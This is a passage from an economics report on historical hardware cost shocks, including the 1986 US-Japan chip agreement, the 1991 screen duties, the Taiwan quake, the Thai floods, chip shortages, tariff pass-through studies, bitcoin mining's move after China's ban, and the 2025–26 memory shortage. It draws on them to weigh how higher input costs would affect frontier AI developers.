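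American computer makers paid more for chips, while long-term supply prices in Japan barely changed. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, points out that the price floor did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign rivals. Chips were also rationed. American buyers complained that they could not get enough, and Irwin thinks Japanese producers probably served customers with long-standing ties first. Making chips in-house did not fully protect buyers. IBM was the world's largest chip producer, mostly for its own machines, yet in 1989 it joined Hewlett-Packard and Tandem in founding a lobby group that opposed the agreement.

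Irwin cites an estimate that the agreement cost chip buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the Brookings Institution, also found that buyers lost more than producers gained. *Flawed policy*, Hart's review of Flamm's book *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996), describes Flamm's argument that the agreement encouraged Japanese producers to form a cartel, first under MITI's guidance and later on their own. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports Flamm's estimate that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer.

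High memory prices led Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai in South Korea, which the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement did not cover, to speed up their entry into the market. Of the American chipmakers, only Texas Instruments and Micron benefited much in DRAM, and Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. No American company that had abandoned DRAM returned to it. In 1989 several chip and computer companies proposed a joint producer called US Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because it raised too little money and large buyers such as Apple and Sun would not commit to future purchases.

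Some companies moved production to get around the minimum prices. Japanese companies opened factories in the United States, and Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia. American electronics companies warned that they might have to make computers overseas. Traders bought chips cheaply in Asia and smuggled them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. By Irwin's account, a car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

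### The 1991 duties on Japanese flat screens

The US International Trade Commission's *Certain High-Information Content Flat Panel Displays and Display Glass Therefor from Japan* (1991) records a three-to-one vote that dumped Japanese screens had injured American screen makers. The government then imposed a duty of 62 per cent on active-matrix liquid-crystal screens, an advanced type that laptop makers had begun to use. Importers of laptops with these screens already fitted paid only the ordinary 4 per cent tariff on computers.

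*Strategies and Policies for the Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995), the main account of the effects, reports that the screen could make up half the cost of producing a laptop. For a laptop that cost $2,000 to make, including $1,000 for the screen, the duty was $620 if it was assembled in the United States and about $80 if it was assembled abroad and imported. With other costs equal, foreign assembly was cheaper whenever the screen made up more than about 6.5 per cent of the laptop's cost.

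Laptop makers quickly moved assembly out of the United States. Toshiba took assembly of its active-matrix laptops back to Japan, Dolch Computer Systems moved production from California to Germany, and Compaq shifted work out of Texas. NEC cancelled plans to assemble laptops in Massachusetts. Hosiden, which made Apple's screens, stopped shipping them to the United States and sent them to Apple's factory in Ireland. IBM and Apple unsuccessfully asked for permission to import screens duty-free into special trade zones at their American plants. IBM closed its assembly plant in North Carolina in 1992.

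The duty did little for American screen makers. No new producer appeared, and no existing one substantially raised its output. Japanese companies could have avoided the duty by making screens in the United States, but officials at Toshiba and NEC said they were having enough trouble making them reliably at home. Tech Monitor reported that Hosiden expected its exports of active-matrix screens to grow despite the duty, from $29 million in 1990 to $44 million in 1991, because its American customers were still buying them for their foreign factories. The one petitioner that made active-matrix screens asked the government to drop the duty in late 1992, and the Commerce Department dropped it in 1993.

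In 1987 the United States imposed 100 per cent tariffs on a list of Japanese goods, including finished laptops, to punish Japan for not keeping to the chip agreement. Japanese companies began assembling laptops in America, partly because of the tariffs. In 1991 the US government replaced the laptop tariff with one on screens, and some of the assembly work left the country again.

Frontier developers have an even stronger incentive than the laptop makers to produce abroad, because no tariff applies to AI services delivered to American customers over the internet. But a data centre takes far longer to relocate than an assembly line. The 1991 move was also small. Over 98 per cent of laptop screens that year were of types not subject to the duty, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that few jobs moved abroad, because companies were moving only final assembly.

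### The 1999 Taiwan earthquake

On 21 September 1999 an earthquake cut power to the Hsinchu science park, home to most of Taiwan's chip factories. I-Connect007 put Taiwan's share of the world's contract chipmaking at more than half and of its motherboards at about 60 per cent. TSMC's buildings withstood the shaking, and its recovery depended on the power supply. Semiconductor Digest reports that full power returned on the fifth day and that TSMC was at 90 per cent of normal output by the eighth.

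The spot price of DRAM (the price for immediate delivery) passed $20 a chip on 23 September, according to Tech Monitor. By the first week of October it was about 20 per cent below its peak. The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999) says that it bottomed out at around $10 as the panic faded. Japanese and Korean producers had expected Taiwan's factories to take longer to recover. Shortages of other Taiwanese parts, such as graphics chips and flash memory, also reduced demand for DRAM by slowing PC shipments.

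PC makers that held little inventory suffered most. *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions* (Papadakis, 2006) followed the share prices of four large PC makers after the earthquake. Those that built machines to order held few parts and had to buy memory at the new price, while those that built to a forecast already had parts. Investors marked down the first group but not the second, and two of the four companies' shares lost about 9 per cent relative to what the market would have predicted. With only four companies, the study can't fully separate the effect of inventory from other differences between them. Holding inventory also had a cost, since companies that bought memory during the panic had too much of it when the price halved.

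The shortage ended before anyone could build a factory or move one, and Taiwan kept its place in the industry.

### The 2011 Thai floods

In October 2011 floods covered industrial estates north of Bangkok, where Western Digital assembled hard disks and several suppliers made parts for them. Thailand produced roughly 40 per cent of the world's hard disks. Western Digital's shipments fell from 57.8 million drives in the third quarter to 28.5 million in the fourth, and its revenue per drive rose from about $47 to $70. The floods did not reach the factories of its main rival, Seagate. Seagate shipped slightly fewer drives than before because parts were scarce, but its quarterly profit rose from $140 million to $563 million.

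Retail buyers faced much larger increases than these averages, and access to supply depended on a buyer's size. Backblaze, then a small online backup company, reported in 2012 that the price of the 3-terabyte drives it used had roughly tripled within weeks. It could not get enough from its usual suppliers, so its staff bought external drives in shops, despite limits on purchases per customer, and took the disks out of their cases. Large PC makers signed long-term supply agreements with the drive makers, paying more than before for a predictable supply.

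No new company began making hard disks after the floods in Thailand. The number of producers fell from five to three within months, because Seagate bought Samsung's hard-disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, leaving Toshiba as the only other producer. The floods did not prompt these deals, which the companies had announced in the spring of 2011, months before the water rose. Western Digital repaired its Thai factories and stayed in the country.

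### The 2020–23 chip shortage

Carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic stopped car sales in spring 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of phones, laptops and data-centre equipment as demand for those products rose. When car sales recovered later that year, little capacity was left for car chips. TSMC reportedly raised prices by up to 20 per cent in 2021, and brokers asked many times the usual price for scarce parts, but the larger problem was getting chips at all. In January 2022 the US Commerce Department reported that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

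Carmakers had to wait behind other chip buyers because they had cancelled their orders, mostly used old types of chip that few companies wanted to build new factories for, and were small customers. Cars accounted for about 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, compared with 48 per cent for smartphones and 33 per cent for high-performance computing. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage.

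Apple, one of TSMC's largest customers, also ran short of chips, but it estimated that it lost about $6 billion in sales in a quarter when it sold $83 billion. Toyota, which had required suppliers to keep months of chips in stock since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, kept up production longer than most carmakers but had to cut it in late 2021. That year it outsold General Motors in the United States, the first time since 1931 that General Motors had not led the market. The shortage changed the ranking of the carmakers, but no major one went out of business.

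The largest lasting change was in where companies make chips. TSMC agreed to build a factory in Japan with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso as shareholders, and one in Germany with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies. Large buyers had refused to commit to US Memories in 1990, but thirty years later some were willing to own part of a factory, with governments paying a large share of the cost. The new sites spread chipmaking across more countries without adding a new leading producer.

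### How memory production narrowed to three firms

In January 2026 DigiTimes described Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as dominating the memory market that American buyers depend on. Dozens of companies had made DRAM at one time. The table lists some of the main exits and rescues.

| Years | What happened | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Intel, Mostek and Motorola leave DRAM | Slump |
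| 1998–99 | Texas Instruments sells its memory business to Micron; Hyundai takes over LG's chip business; NEC and Hitachi combine their DRAM operations, later called Elpida | Long slump, Asian financial crisis |
| 2001–02 | Toshiba sells its American DRAM plant to Micron; creditors rescue Hynix, formerly Hyundai's chip business | Glut |
| 2009 | Qimonda, of Germany, files for insolvency | Glut, global financial crisis |
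| 2012–13 | Elpida goes bankrupt and Micron buys it | Glut, strong yen |

Companies left the DRAM business when memory was cheap. Irwin reports that every US merchant producer except Texas Instruments and Micron had abandoned DRAM by the end of 1985, before the 1986 agreement. When prices rose in 1988, new producers expanded. Shocks that made memory expensive therefore hurt buyers but did not cause the consolidation among producers.

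Irwin explains that slumps were so dangerous because companies had to spend heavily on research and factories for each generation of chip, then had only a few years to recover the money. Producing one more chip cost little, so in a slump companies cut prices to keep their factories busy. Experience also lowered costs, which favoured the largest producers.

A company's chance of surviving a slump depended on how long it could keep losing money. In 1985–86 American memory producers lost $2 billion and Japanese ones reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor, but the American companies left the market. Hynix survived 2001 because its creditors, some of them government-owned banks, agreed to a $7 billion bailout (Prusa 2008). Micron offered $3.4 billion for Hynix's memory business in early 2002, but Hynix's board turned it down. If the creditors had refused or the sale had gone through,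 the memory market might have only two main producers today.

Some sudden shocks added to the pressure. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 led the Korean government to push Hyundai and LG to merge their chip businesses. The Thai floods probably hurt Elpida further, because manufacturers could build fewer PCs and so bought less memory. But in both cases the market was already weak.

The 1986 agreement probably had more effect on which companies survived than on how many did. The high prices that followed led Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (later LG) to enter the DRAM market faster. Hyundai's and Goldstar's chip businesses later became SK Hynix. The same prices helped Micron grow, which had asked for protection from Japanese imports. The Japanese producers that earned the most from the agreement in 1988 have all since left DRAM.

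Frontier developers buy memory, but the AI models they sell have similar economics, with high initial costs and short lives. If the memory industry is a guide, a fall in the price of AI services could drive out more developers than a rise in the price of chips, and developers with rich parent companies would be the most likely to survive. Higher hardware costs would matter most during a price war, when weaker developers were already losing money.

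### The missing comparison group

The effect of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement is hard to isolate because it coincided with a boom in computer sales. DRAM prices would have risen somewhat anyway. The closest comparison is EPROM, another kind of memory chip covered by the same minimum prices, where Irwin found no price bubble. American companies had never left the EPROM market, and Japanese producers had a smaller share of it, which gave them less power to raise prices. This suggests that DRAM prices rose because of both the agreement and the small number of producers outside Japan. But the comparison covers only two products, and demand for them may have differed.

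It is just as hard to tell why a buyer closed a factory. IBM closed a factory in North Carolina after the screen duty, but computer companies were making large job cuts in the early 1990s for other reasons. The histories also cover prices, jobs and factories in more detail than the number of buyers. They include many examples of computer makers paying more, changing suppliers or moving work, but few that could show whether an expensive part forced one out of the market.

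The five episodes are also well known because their effects were large or surprising, so judging the danger of earthquakes from 1999 alone would overestimate it. An earthquake in April 2024 reduced a quarter's DRAM output by about 1 per cent, according to AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2*. After another in December 2025, TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake* found that spare capacity and inventory had made up for the losses.

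Computer makers were also less exposed to higher part prices than frontier developers, which spend most of their money on compute. A computer maker could usually pass some of the increase on to customers, and every part but the screen was a modest share of its costs. Estimating how buyers in general respond to a more expensive input requires data on many firms or products, some affected by a shock and some not. Statistical studies of tariffs use this kind of data.

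## Statistical studies of tariffs and energy prices

There are too few frontier developers to compare those hit by a cost shock with those that weren't. Economists have made that comparison for thousands of other firms. If employment falls 3 per cent in industries that use steel subject to a tariff and 1 per cent in industries that don't, they attribute the 2-point difference to the tariff. The method assumes that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It also doesn't measure any effect common to both groups, such as a slowdown in the whole economy.

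### Who pays a tariff

The importer pays the duty to customs, but the foreign seller can bear part of it by cutting its price. Economists call the share the importer bears the pass-through rate. Suppose a server costs $100,000 and the United States imposes a 25 per cent duty. If the seller keeps its price, the importer pays $125,000 and pass-through is complete. If the seller cuts its price to $90,000, the importer pays $112,500 and pass-through is half. A seller has more reason to cut its price when it would otherwise lose customers, or when producing less lowers its unit costs. A memory maker that can sell its whole output outside the United States has little reason to cut its price.

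Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, calculated the tariff rates importers actually paid on about 19,000 products by dividing the duties collected each month by the value of the imports. The average rate in September 2025 was 14.1 per cent, about half the 27.4 per cent set in law. The rate on semiconductors was 9 per cent instead of 24, because the government had exempted many of them from the tariffs announced that April. Companies also claimed duty-free treatment under the regional trade agreement on nearly 90 per cent of imports from Canada and Mexico, up from less than 50 per cent in 2024. Mexico is a major source of American servers, but a server qualifies only if enough of its value comes from North America.

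Gopinath and Neiman estimate pass-through at 80 per cent for the 2018–19 duties and 94 per cent for the 2025 duties, though they lowered the 2025 estimate to 92 per cent in the published version. They think the 2025 rate is higher partly because exporters had less time to adjust. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, also found that nearly 90 per cent of the burden fell on American firms and consumers.

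Other economists put the importers' share much lower. *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, by Durante and York, describes a study in which Caroline Freund weighted each product by how much of it the United States had imported before the tariffs. She found that importers bore 53 per cent. She measured price as the value of a shipment divided by its quantity. This figure also falls when importers switch to cheaper versions of a product, and her adjustments may not remove all of that effect. Durante and York also cite Ganapati and Hottman, who estimate pass-through in 2018–19 at 60 per cent after allowing for the higher unit costs of exporters that ship less.

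Pass-through also varies between products. WITA's *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a column by Freund, reports that Chinese toy exporters absorbed about 80 per cent of their tariff increase and South Korean carmakers about half. *Heterogeneous Impacts of the Section 301 Tariffs* compares products subject to the 2018–19 duties on China with products that the government had proposed to tax and then spared. This is an unusually close comparison group, although the spared products may still have differed from the taxed ones. Importers paid all of the first two waves of duties but very little of the third.

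The disagreement over how much of a tariff importers bear matters for AI because servers are a large part of a data centre's cost. A 25 per cent duty on servers would raise the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model data centre by about 14 per cent if importers bore 94 per cent of the duty, but by only 8 per cent if they bore 53 per cent. The higher estimates seem more applicable during a shortage, when sellers can easily find other customers.

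### What dearer inputs did to the firms that used them

Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, compared American manufacturing industries by their exposure to the new tariffs. They measured how much of each industry's costs came from newly taxed imports, how much of its domestic market those imports had supplied, and how much of its output faced retaliatory tariffs abroad. They then tracked monthly employment, output and prices, after removing earlier trends.

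Flaaen and Pierce's 2025 estimates show that the tariffs reduced manufacturing employment by 2.6 per cent, or about 320,000 jobs. Higher input costs lowered employment by 1.8 per cent and foreign retaliation by 1.0 per cent, while protection from imports raised it by only 0.3 per cent. Companies more exposed to higher input costs responded mainly by hiring fewer people, but they also charged more. In the 2019 version, factory prices were 4.1 per cent higher in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Output did not clearly change, which Flaaen and Pierce attribute to the record backlog of orders that manufacturers had when the tariffs began. They note that their estimates cover only the short run.

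AI developers would be far more exposed than any of these industries. By September 2018, new duties covered 17.6 per cent of costs for makers of aluminium sheet and foil, the most exposed industry, and 8.4 per cent for the next. Servers make up 60 per cent of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site, so applying the manufacturing results to AI means extrapolating well beyond the data.

*Trade Wars on the Income Statement* (Barbiero, Sheremirov and colleagues, 2026) combined shipping records with company accounts and found that higher costs from tariffs in 2025 reduced sales by about 1 percentage point at a firm with average exposure, with no effect on profit margins or investment. Company accounts cover firms that investors already finance, and a young developer with large losses might have to cut investment sooner.

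Handley, Kamal and Monarch (2024) come closer to counting buyers in *Supply Chain Adjustments to Tariff Shocks*. Using confidential trade records, they found that imports of taxed goods fell in 2018–19 mainly because companies stopped importing, ended relationships with suppliers or never started importing. A company that stops importing a part may still buy it at home, so the study does not measure how many companies closed. Imports fell less where a few suppliers dominated. Accelerators are an extreme case, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has few other places to buy them.

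Large companies also have more ways to avoid a tariff. Javorcik, Pierce and Wisniewski (2025), in *Importers Big and Small*, used records of every American import transaction and found that companies responded to the duties on China by buying from more countries and by buying a larger share from their own foreign affiliates, which is possible only for companies that have them. Atlanta Fed (2025) found that importers with fewer than 50 employees often rely on one supplier or one country, and that their tariff rates rose especially sharply in 2025. It had to estimate the value of their shipments from volumes and average prices, so the size of the gap between small and large importers is uncertain. The leading American developers all have at least 50 employees, but some of the smaller cloud companies that could rent compute to newcomers do not.

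### Washing machines and the breadth of a tariff

Producers can avoid a tariff on one country by moving production elsewhere, but this is harder when the tariff covers nearly all countries. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, tested this with American duties on washing machines. The duties of 2012 and 2016 covered machines from South Korea and China. Manufacturers moved production to other countries, and American prices fell or barely changed. The 2018 tariffs covered nearly every source country, and the price of washers rose by nearly 12 per cent.

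Dryers, which the tariffs did not cover, rose in price by the same amount as washing machines. Shops often sell the two as a pair, and sellers apparently spread the cost over both. American brands raised their prices too. Together, these effects raised consumer prices by more than the tariff alone would have added. A cloud company that sells computing, storage and networking together could similarly recover a duty on servers by charging more for storage and networking. The washing-machine study covers one product and a few large manufacturers, so another company's pricing decisions around the same time could have affected the result.

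For AI, the study suggests that a duty on servers from one country would mostly change where manufacturers assemble them, while a duty on servers from all countries would give companies more reason to build data centres abroad.

### Higher margins for protected sellers

When a tariff makes imports more expensive, domestic sellers can raise their own prices. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices*, attribute 36 per cent of the effect of tariffs on American consumer prices to more expensive inputs and higher markups by domestic producers. These effects take nine to twelve months to appear, so early estimates miss much of them.

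Konings and Vandenbussche (2002), in *Does Antidumping Protection raise Market Power?*, measured the change in margins at 1,666 European producers involved in nine dumping cases opened in 1996. They inferred how far each firm's price exceeded its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by comparing growth in its sales with growth in its spending on labour, materials and capital. Before protection, prices were on average about 32 per cent above marginal cost. During protection, the margin was 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

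The change in margins varied widely between industries. Margins rose by about 16 points in farmed salmon, where Norway, the only country under investigation, had supplied 93 per cent of imports from outside the EU. They did not rise in seamless steel pipes or artificial corundum, an abrasive, where prices had been close to marginal cost before the duties. As a check, Konings and Vandenbussche looked at firms in the same industries in Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, which the EU's antidumping policy did not cover, and found no significant rise. The company accounts cover everything a firm sells, so the estimated effect is probably too small. In a later study of about 4,000 producers, they found that margins rose except where buyers could easily switch to imports from other countries.

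This result implies higher prices for frontier developers that rent computing capacity. After a duty on servers, the protected sellers would include the cloud companies that already own accelerators in the United States. They could charge more for existing capacity without having paid the duty on it, and developers that own their chips would avoid the increase. The European evidence suggests that the increase would be small if renters could easily switch to data centres abroad.

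### Who won exemptions

Exemptions can turn a general tariff into a selective shock. The US Trade Representative granted exemptions from the 2018–19 duties on Chinese goods. Companies filed a separate request for each product, and each approval covered all importers of that product. The Paris School of Economics' *Exclusions for Sale?* (2025), which summarises research by Chor, Grant and Li, reports that the scheme exempted $53 billion of imports, or 15.8 per cent of those targeted.

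Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 exemption requests from listed companies, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent. They compared approval rates with each company's political donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, before anyone expected the tariffs. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the White House, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying raised it by 2.2 points, while one in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. They estimate that political spending accounted for a net 94 of the 1,024 approvals. A company's size made almost no difference after they controlled for the official criteria and other company characteristics.

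One of those criteria casts some doubt on the estimates. The office said it would be less likely to exempt products that were strategically important to China, and Fotak and colleagues estimate that such products were 67 points less likely to win approval. That is hard to reconcile with their own summary of the data, in which these products make up 62 per cent of approved requests and only 35 per cent of rejected ones. The estimates for donations barely change when the model leaves out the official criteria, so they look more reliable. The effect of lobbying is weaker, and loses statistical significance once the model compares only companies in the same state. The result on size covers only listed companies, not small private firms.

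The design of an exemption scheme seems to affect how much politics matters. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and exemption approvals for the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, where an inspector general oversaw the Commerce Department's decisions. In 2025, according to Gopinath and Neiman, the government also offered exemptions to particular companies, such as those that promised to build factories in the United States. A company exemption can put rivals at a disadvantage by leaving them to pay the full duty, whereas a product exemption lowers costs for every developer that imports the product.

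### Electricity and gas prices

Factories pay different energy prices because they use different fuels and hold different contracts. *The impact of energy prices on socioeconomic and environmental performance* (Marin and Vona, 2021) uses those differences to study French manufacturing sites from 1997 to 2015. A national rise in gas prices, for example, raises costs more at a site that burns a lot of gas than at one that runs on electricity. A 10 per cent rise in energy prices reduced energy use by about 6 per cent and employment by less than 1 per cent, with most of the job losses in energy-intensive industries that face foreign competition. Prices in that period mostly moved gradually, so the results may not apply to a sudden doubling.

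Small changes in total employment can hide changes in which firms survive. In *The effect of energy prices and environmental policy stringency on manufacturing employment in OECD countries*, an OECD study, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Stadler (2020) found that higher energy prices made firms more likely to close, while the survivors employed slightly more people. This pattern would leave an industry with fewer firms, although firms can also disappear from company databases without closing.

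German evidence suggests that many plants can cope with higher electricity prices. Gerster and Lamp's *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* compares plants that gained an exemption from an electricity surcharge with similar plants that kept paying it. The exempt plants used more electricity, but the study found no evidence that they sold more, exported more or employed more people.

The gas crisis of 2022 was a much larger shock. Russia cut its pipeline deliveries to Europe, and at the peak in August the wholesale price of gas was more than ten times its level of a few years earlier. Output in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by roughly a fifth during the year, while industry as a whole held up much better. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain the difference partly by companies switching fuels and importing gas-intensive materials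 instead of making them. One such material was ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, and in 2023 the chemical company BASF announced that it would close one of its two ammonia plants in Ludwigshafen. Nearly every European factory faced the shock, and governments subsidised many of them, so there is no clean comparison group.

As with ammonia, a company can train an AI model in one country and sell it in another. But electricity is only a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, while gas is most of the cost of making ammonia.

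### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest example of a whole computing industry that had to move. Miners use specialised chips to compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. A miner's expected income therefore depends on its share of total computing power, as in the contest model of AI developers. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities ordered mines to shut down.

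The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, uses the internet addresses of machines connected to cooperating mining pools to estimate where miners operate.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Canada | 3% | 10% | 6% |

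The Bitcoin network lost 38 per cent of its computing power in June 2021, by the Cambridge estimate, and had recovered by December, partly because Chinese machines started up again abroad. The estimate put China's share at zero in August, which was probably wrong, since some miners had hidden their location by routing their traffic through other countries. China's share reappeared at about 22 per cent in September. The mining pools that share data with Cambridge also cover only about a third of the network.

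Measured by squared shares, mining in April 2021 was about as dispersed as if four countries had equal shares, and in January 2022 as if nearly five did. Most of the dispersal happened before April 2021, since China's share had been about 75 per cent in September 2019. It may not have lasted. In a 2025 survey by the Cambridge centre, the United States accounted for about 75 per cent of the activity that mining companies reported. The survey covers only companies that chose to answer, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier map, but it suggests that one dominant country may have replaced another.

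The Cambridge map records where machines run, not who owns them, so it cannot show whether ownership also spread. BIT Mining, a Chinese operator listed in New York, began shipping machines to Kazakhstan in June 2021. A move like that changes the map but not the machines' owner. Ownership was very concentrated before the ban. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, traced payments from mining pools to individual miners and found that about 50 miners (0.1 per cent) controlled close to half of the capacity. Concentration rose when the price of bitcoin fell and eased after the price climbed. As in the memory industry, falling revenue did more to concentrate ownership than expensive inputs did.

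### Why AI training would move less readily

Miners have much more reason than AI developers to seek cheap power. In the 2025 Cambridge survey, electricity made up more than 80 per cent of miners' cash operating costs, which exclude the cost of the machines.

Existing accelerators would also lose much of their value during a move. The racks for 100,000 accelerators cost about $4.2 billion, and at the 32 per cent yearly loss that Cottier and colleagues assume, six idle months would cost about $670 million. The same cluster costs about $280 million a year to run, so even free electricity at the new site would take more than two years to make up for that loss. Mining machines also lose value quickly, but Chinese miners faced a ban and had to move their machines or switch them off.

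Governments can also block relocation. Advanced accelerators need an American export licence for many destinations, while mining machines could go to almost any country that would accept them. Countries that accept the machines may run short of power. The influx of miners strained Kazakhstan's grid, and the grid operator cut off their electricity in January 2022, which helps explain the country's lower share of mining that month.

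Finally, AI developers can often afford to stay where they are. A miner has to move or stop when its costs exceed the market price of its output, but investors have been willing to finance frontier developers' spending far ahead of revenue. A well-funded developer can therefore pay a tariff or a higher power bill while it builds its next site elsewhere. A developer without that funding is closer to the miner's position, and it may also lack the licences or capital to move.

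## Price and ownership data from the 2025–26 hardware shortage

Frontier AI faced a hardware cost shock in 2025 and 2026. Memory chips became scarce and several times more expensive, and by February 2026 accelerators were very hard to rent at short notice. Market reports show what different buyers paid and who could not get hardware. Epoch AI's estimates show who owned and used compute as the shortage began.

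### Why memory ran short

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both HBM and ordinary DRAM on wafers, thin silicon discs that they cut into chips. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so a producer that moves 10 of every 100 DRAM wafers to HBM makes 10 per cent less DRAM and almost 7 per cent less memory in total.

All three moved capacity this way because AI data centres were their most profitable customers. Deloitte reports that producers also shifted NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, towards storage drives for AI data centres. Memory sales volume rose little in early 2026, so most of the revenue growth came from higher prices.

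Large customers ordered far ahead. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI, whose Stargate data-centre project was expected to need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything, but they gave other buyers a reason to secure supply early. Deloitte cites a February 2026 report that even Winbond, a much smaller Taiwanese producer, had no capacity left to sell before 2028.

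High prices will take years to bring much new supply. Deloitte expects the three big producers to more than quadruple their capital spending between 2024 and 2027, but a memory factory takes three to five years to build and bring to full output, so Deloitte expects no relief until 2029 or 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* expects new plants in Japan and Korea to contribute sooner, from 2027 or 2028. Even two years is a long time for a frontier developer, because the record for computing capacity at one site will grow more than tenfold in that time if it keeps doubling every seven months.

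### How far memory prices rose

Producers and large buyers usually renegotiate DRAM contract prices every quarter. Deloitte says the price of server DRAM roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) relays press reports of rises of about 80 per cent in the second quarter, 40 per cent in the third and 20 per cent in the fourth. Together, the four increases would make DRAM about six times as expensive at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. The figures don't all cover the same products, and Deloitte expected only a fourfold rise for the year.

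Forecasts from the market researcher TrendForce have been lower. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reports that it expected contract prices to rise 13 to 18 per cent in the third quarter, less than half the rise the press later reported. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives its fourth-quarter forecast as 10 to 15 per cent. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives its forecasts for the four quarters of 2027, which add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 per cent, so a company that waited a year to buy memory would pay more if the forecasts held.

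Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading producers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters, so slower price growth does not mean that supply has recovered. Producers have little reason to cut output that far when prices are so high, so the figure probably refers to the supply left for other customers after the largest buyers take their share.

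Memory has become a large part of hyperscalers' capital spending. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2026 that it would take about 30 per cent of that spending that year, up from about 8 per cent in 2023 and 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, put the share at 47 per cent for 2026 and 68 per cent for 2027. It also forecast that total capital spending would rise 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027. At those rates, a company that spent $100 in 2025 would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. Hyperscalers are unlikely to cut their other spending while their budgets grow by half, so the 68 per cent forecast is probably too high.

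The price of complete AI servers rose much less than the price of the memory in them. SemiAnalysis expected servers with Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, to cost up to 20 per cent more by the end of 2026. A 20 per cent rise in server prices would add about 12 per cent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model data centre. In July, 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏* cited interviews by The Information in which a cloud executive said racks of the newer GB300 cost 10 to 15 per cent more than normal, or about $5 million each. A seller of Nvidia servers said the cost of some components could change by 40 per cent in a week, so it was impossible to hold a quote for long.

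### What it cost to rent an accelerator

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and brokers each month about the price of renting an H100 under a one-year contract. The ranges below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, cover the middle half of the prices.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
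| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's H100 rental prices rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, returning to its spring 2024 level. At the rate of obsolescence that Cottier and colleagues assume, an H100 would have lost about 13 per cent of its value over those five months. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals and sells price data, so it has a commercial interest in this market. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese trade sources for a smaller rise over the same period.

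SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* traces part of the increase to memory. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. Meanwhile, demand for coding agents, image generation and open models took up most of the spare capacity in January and February.

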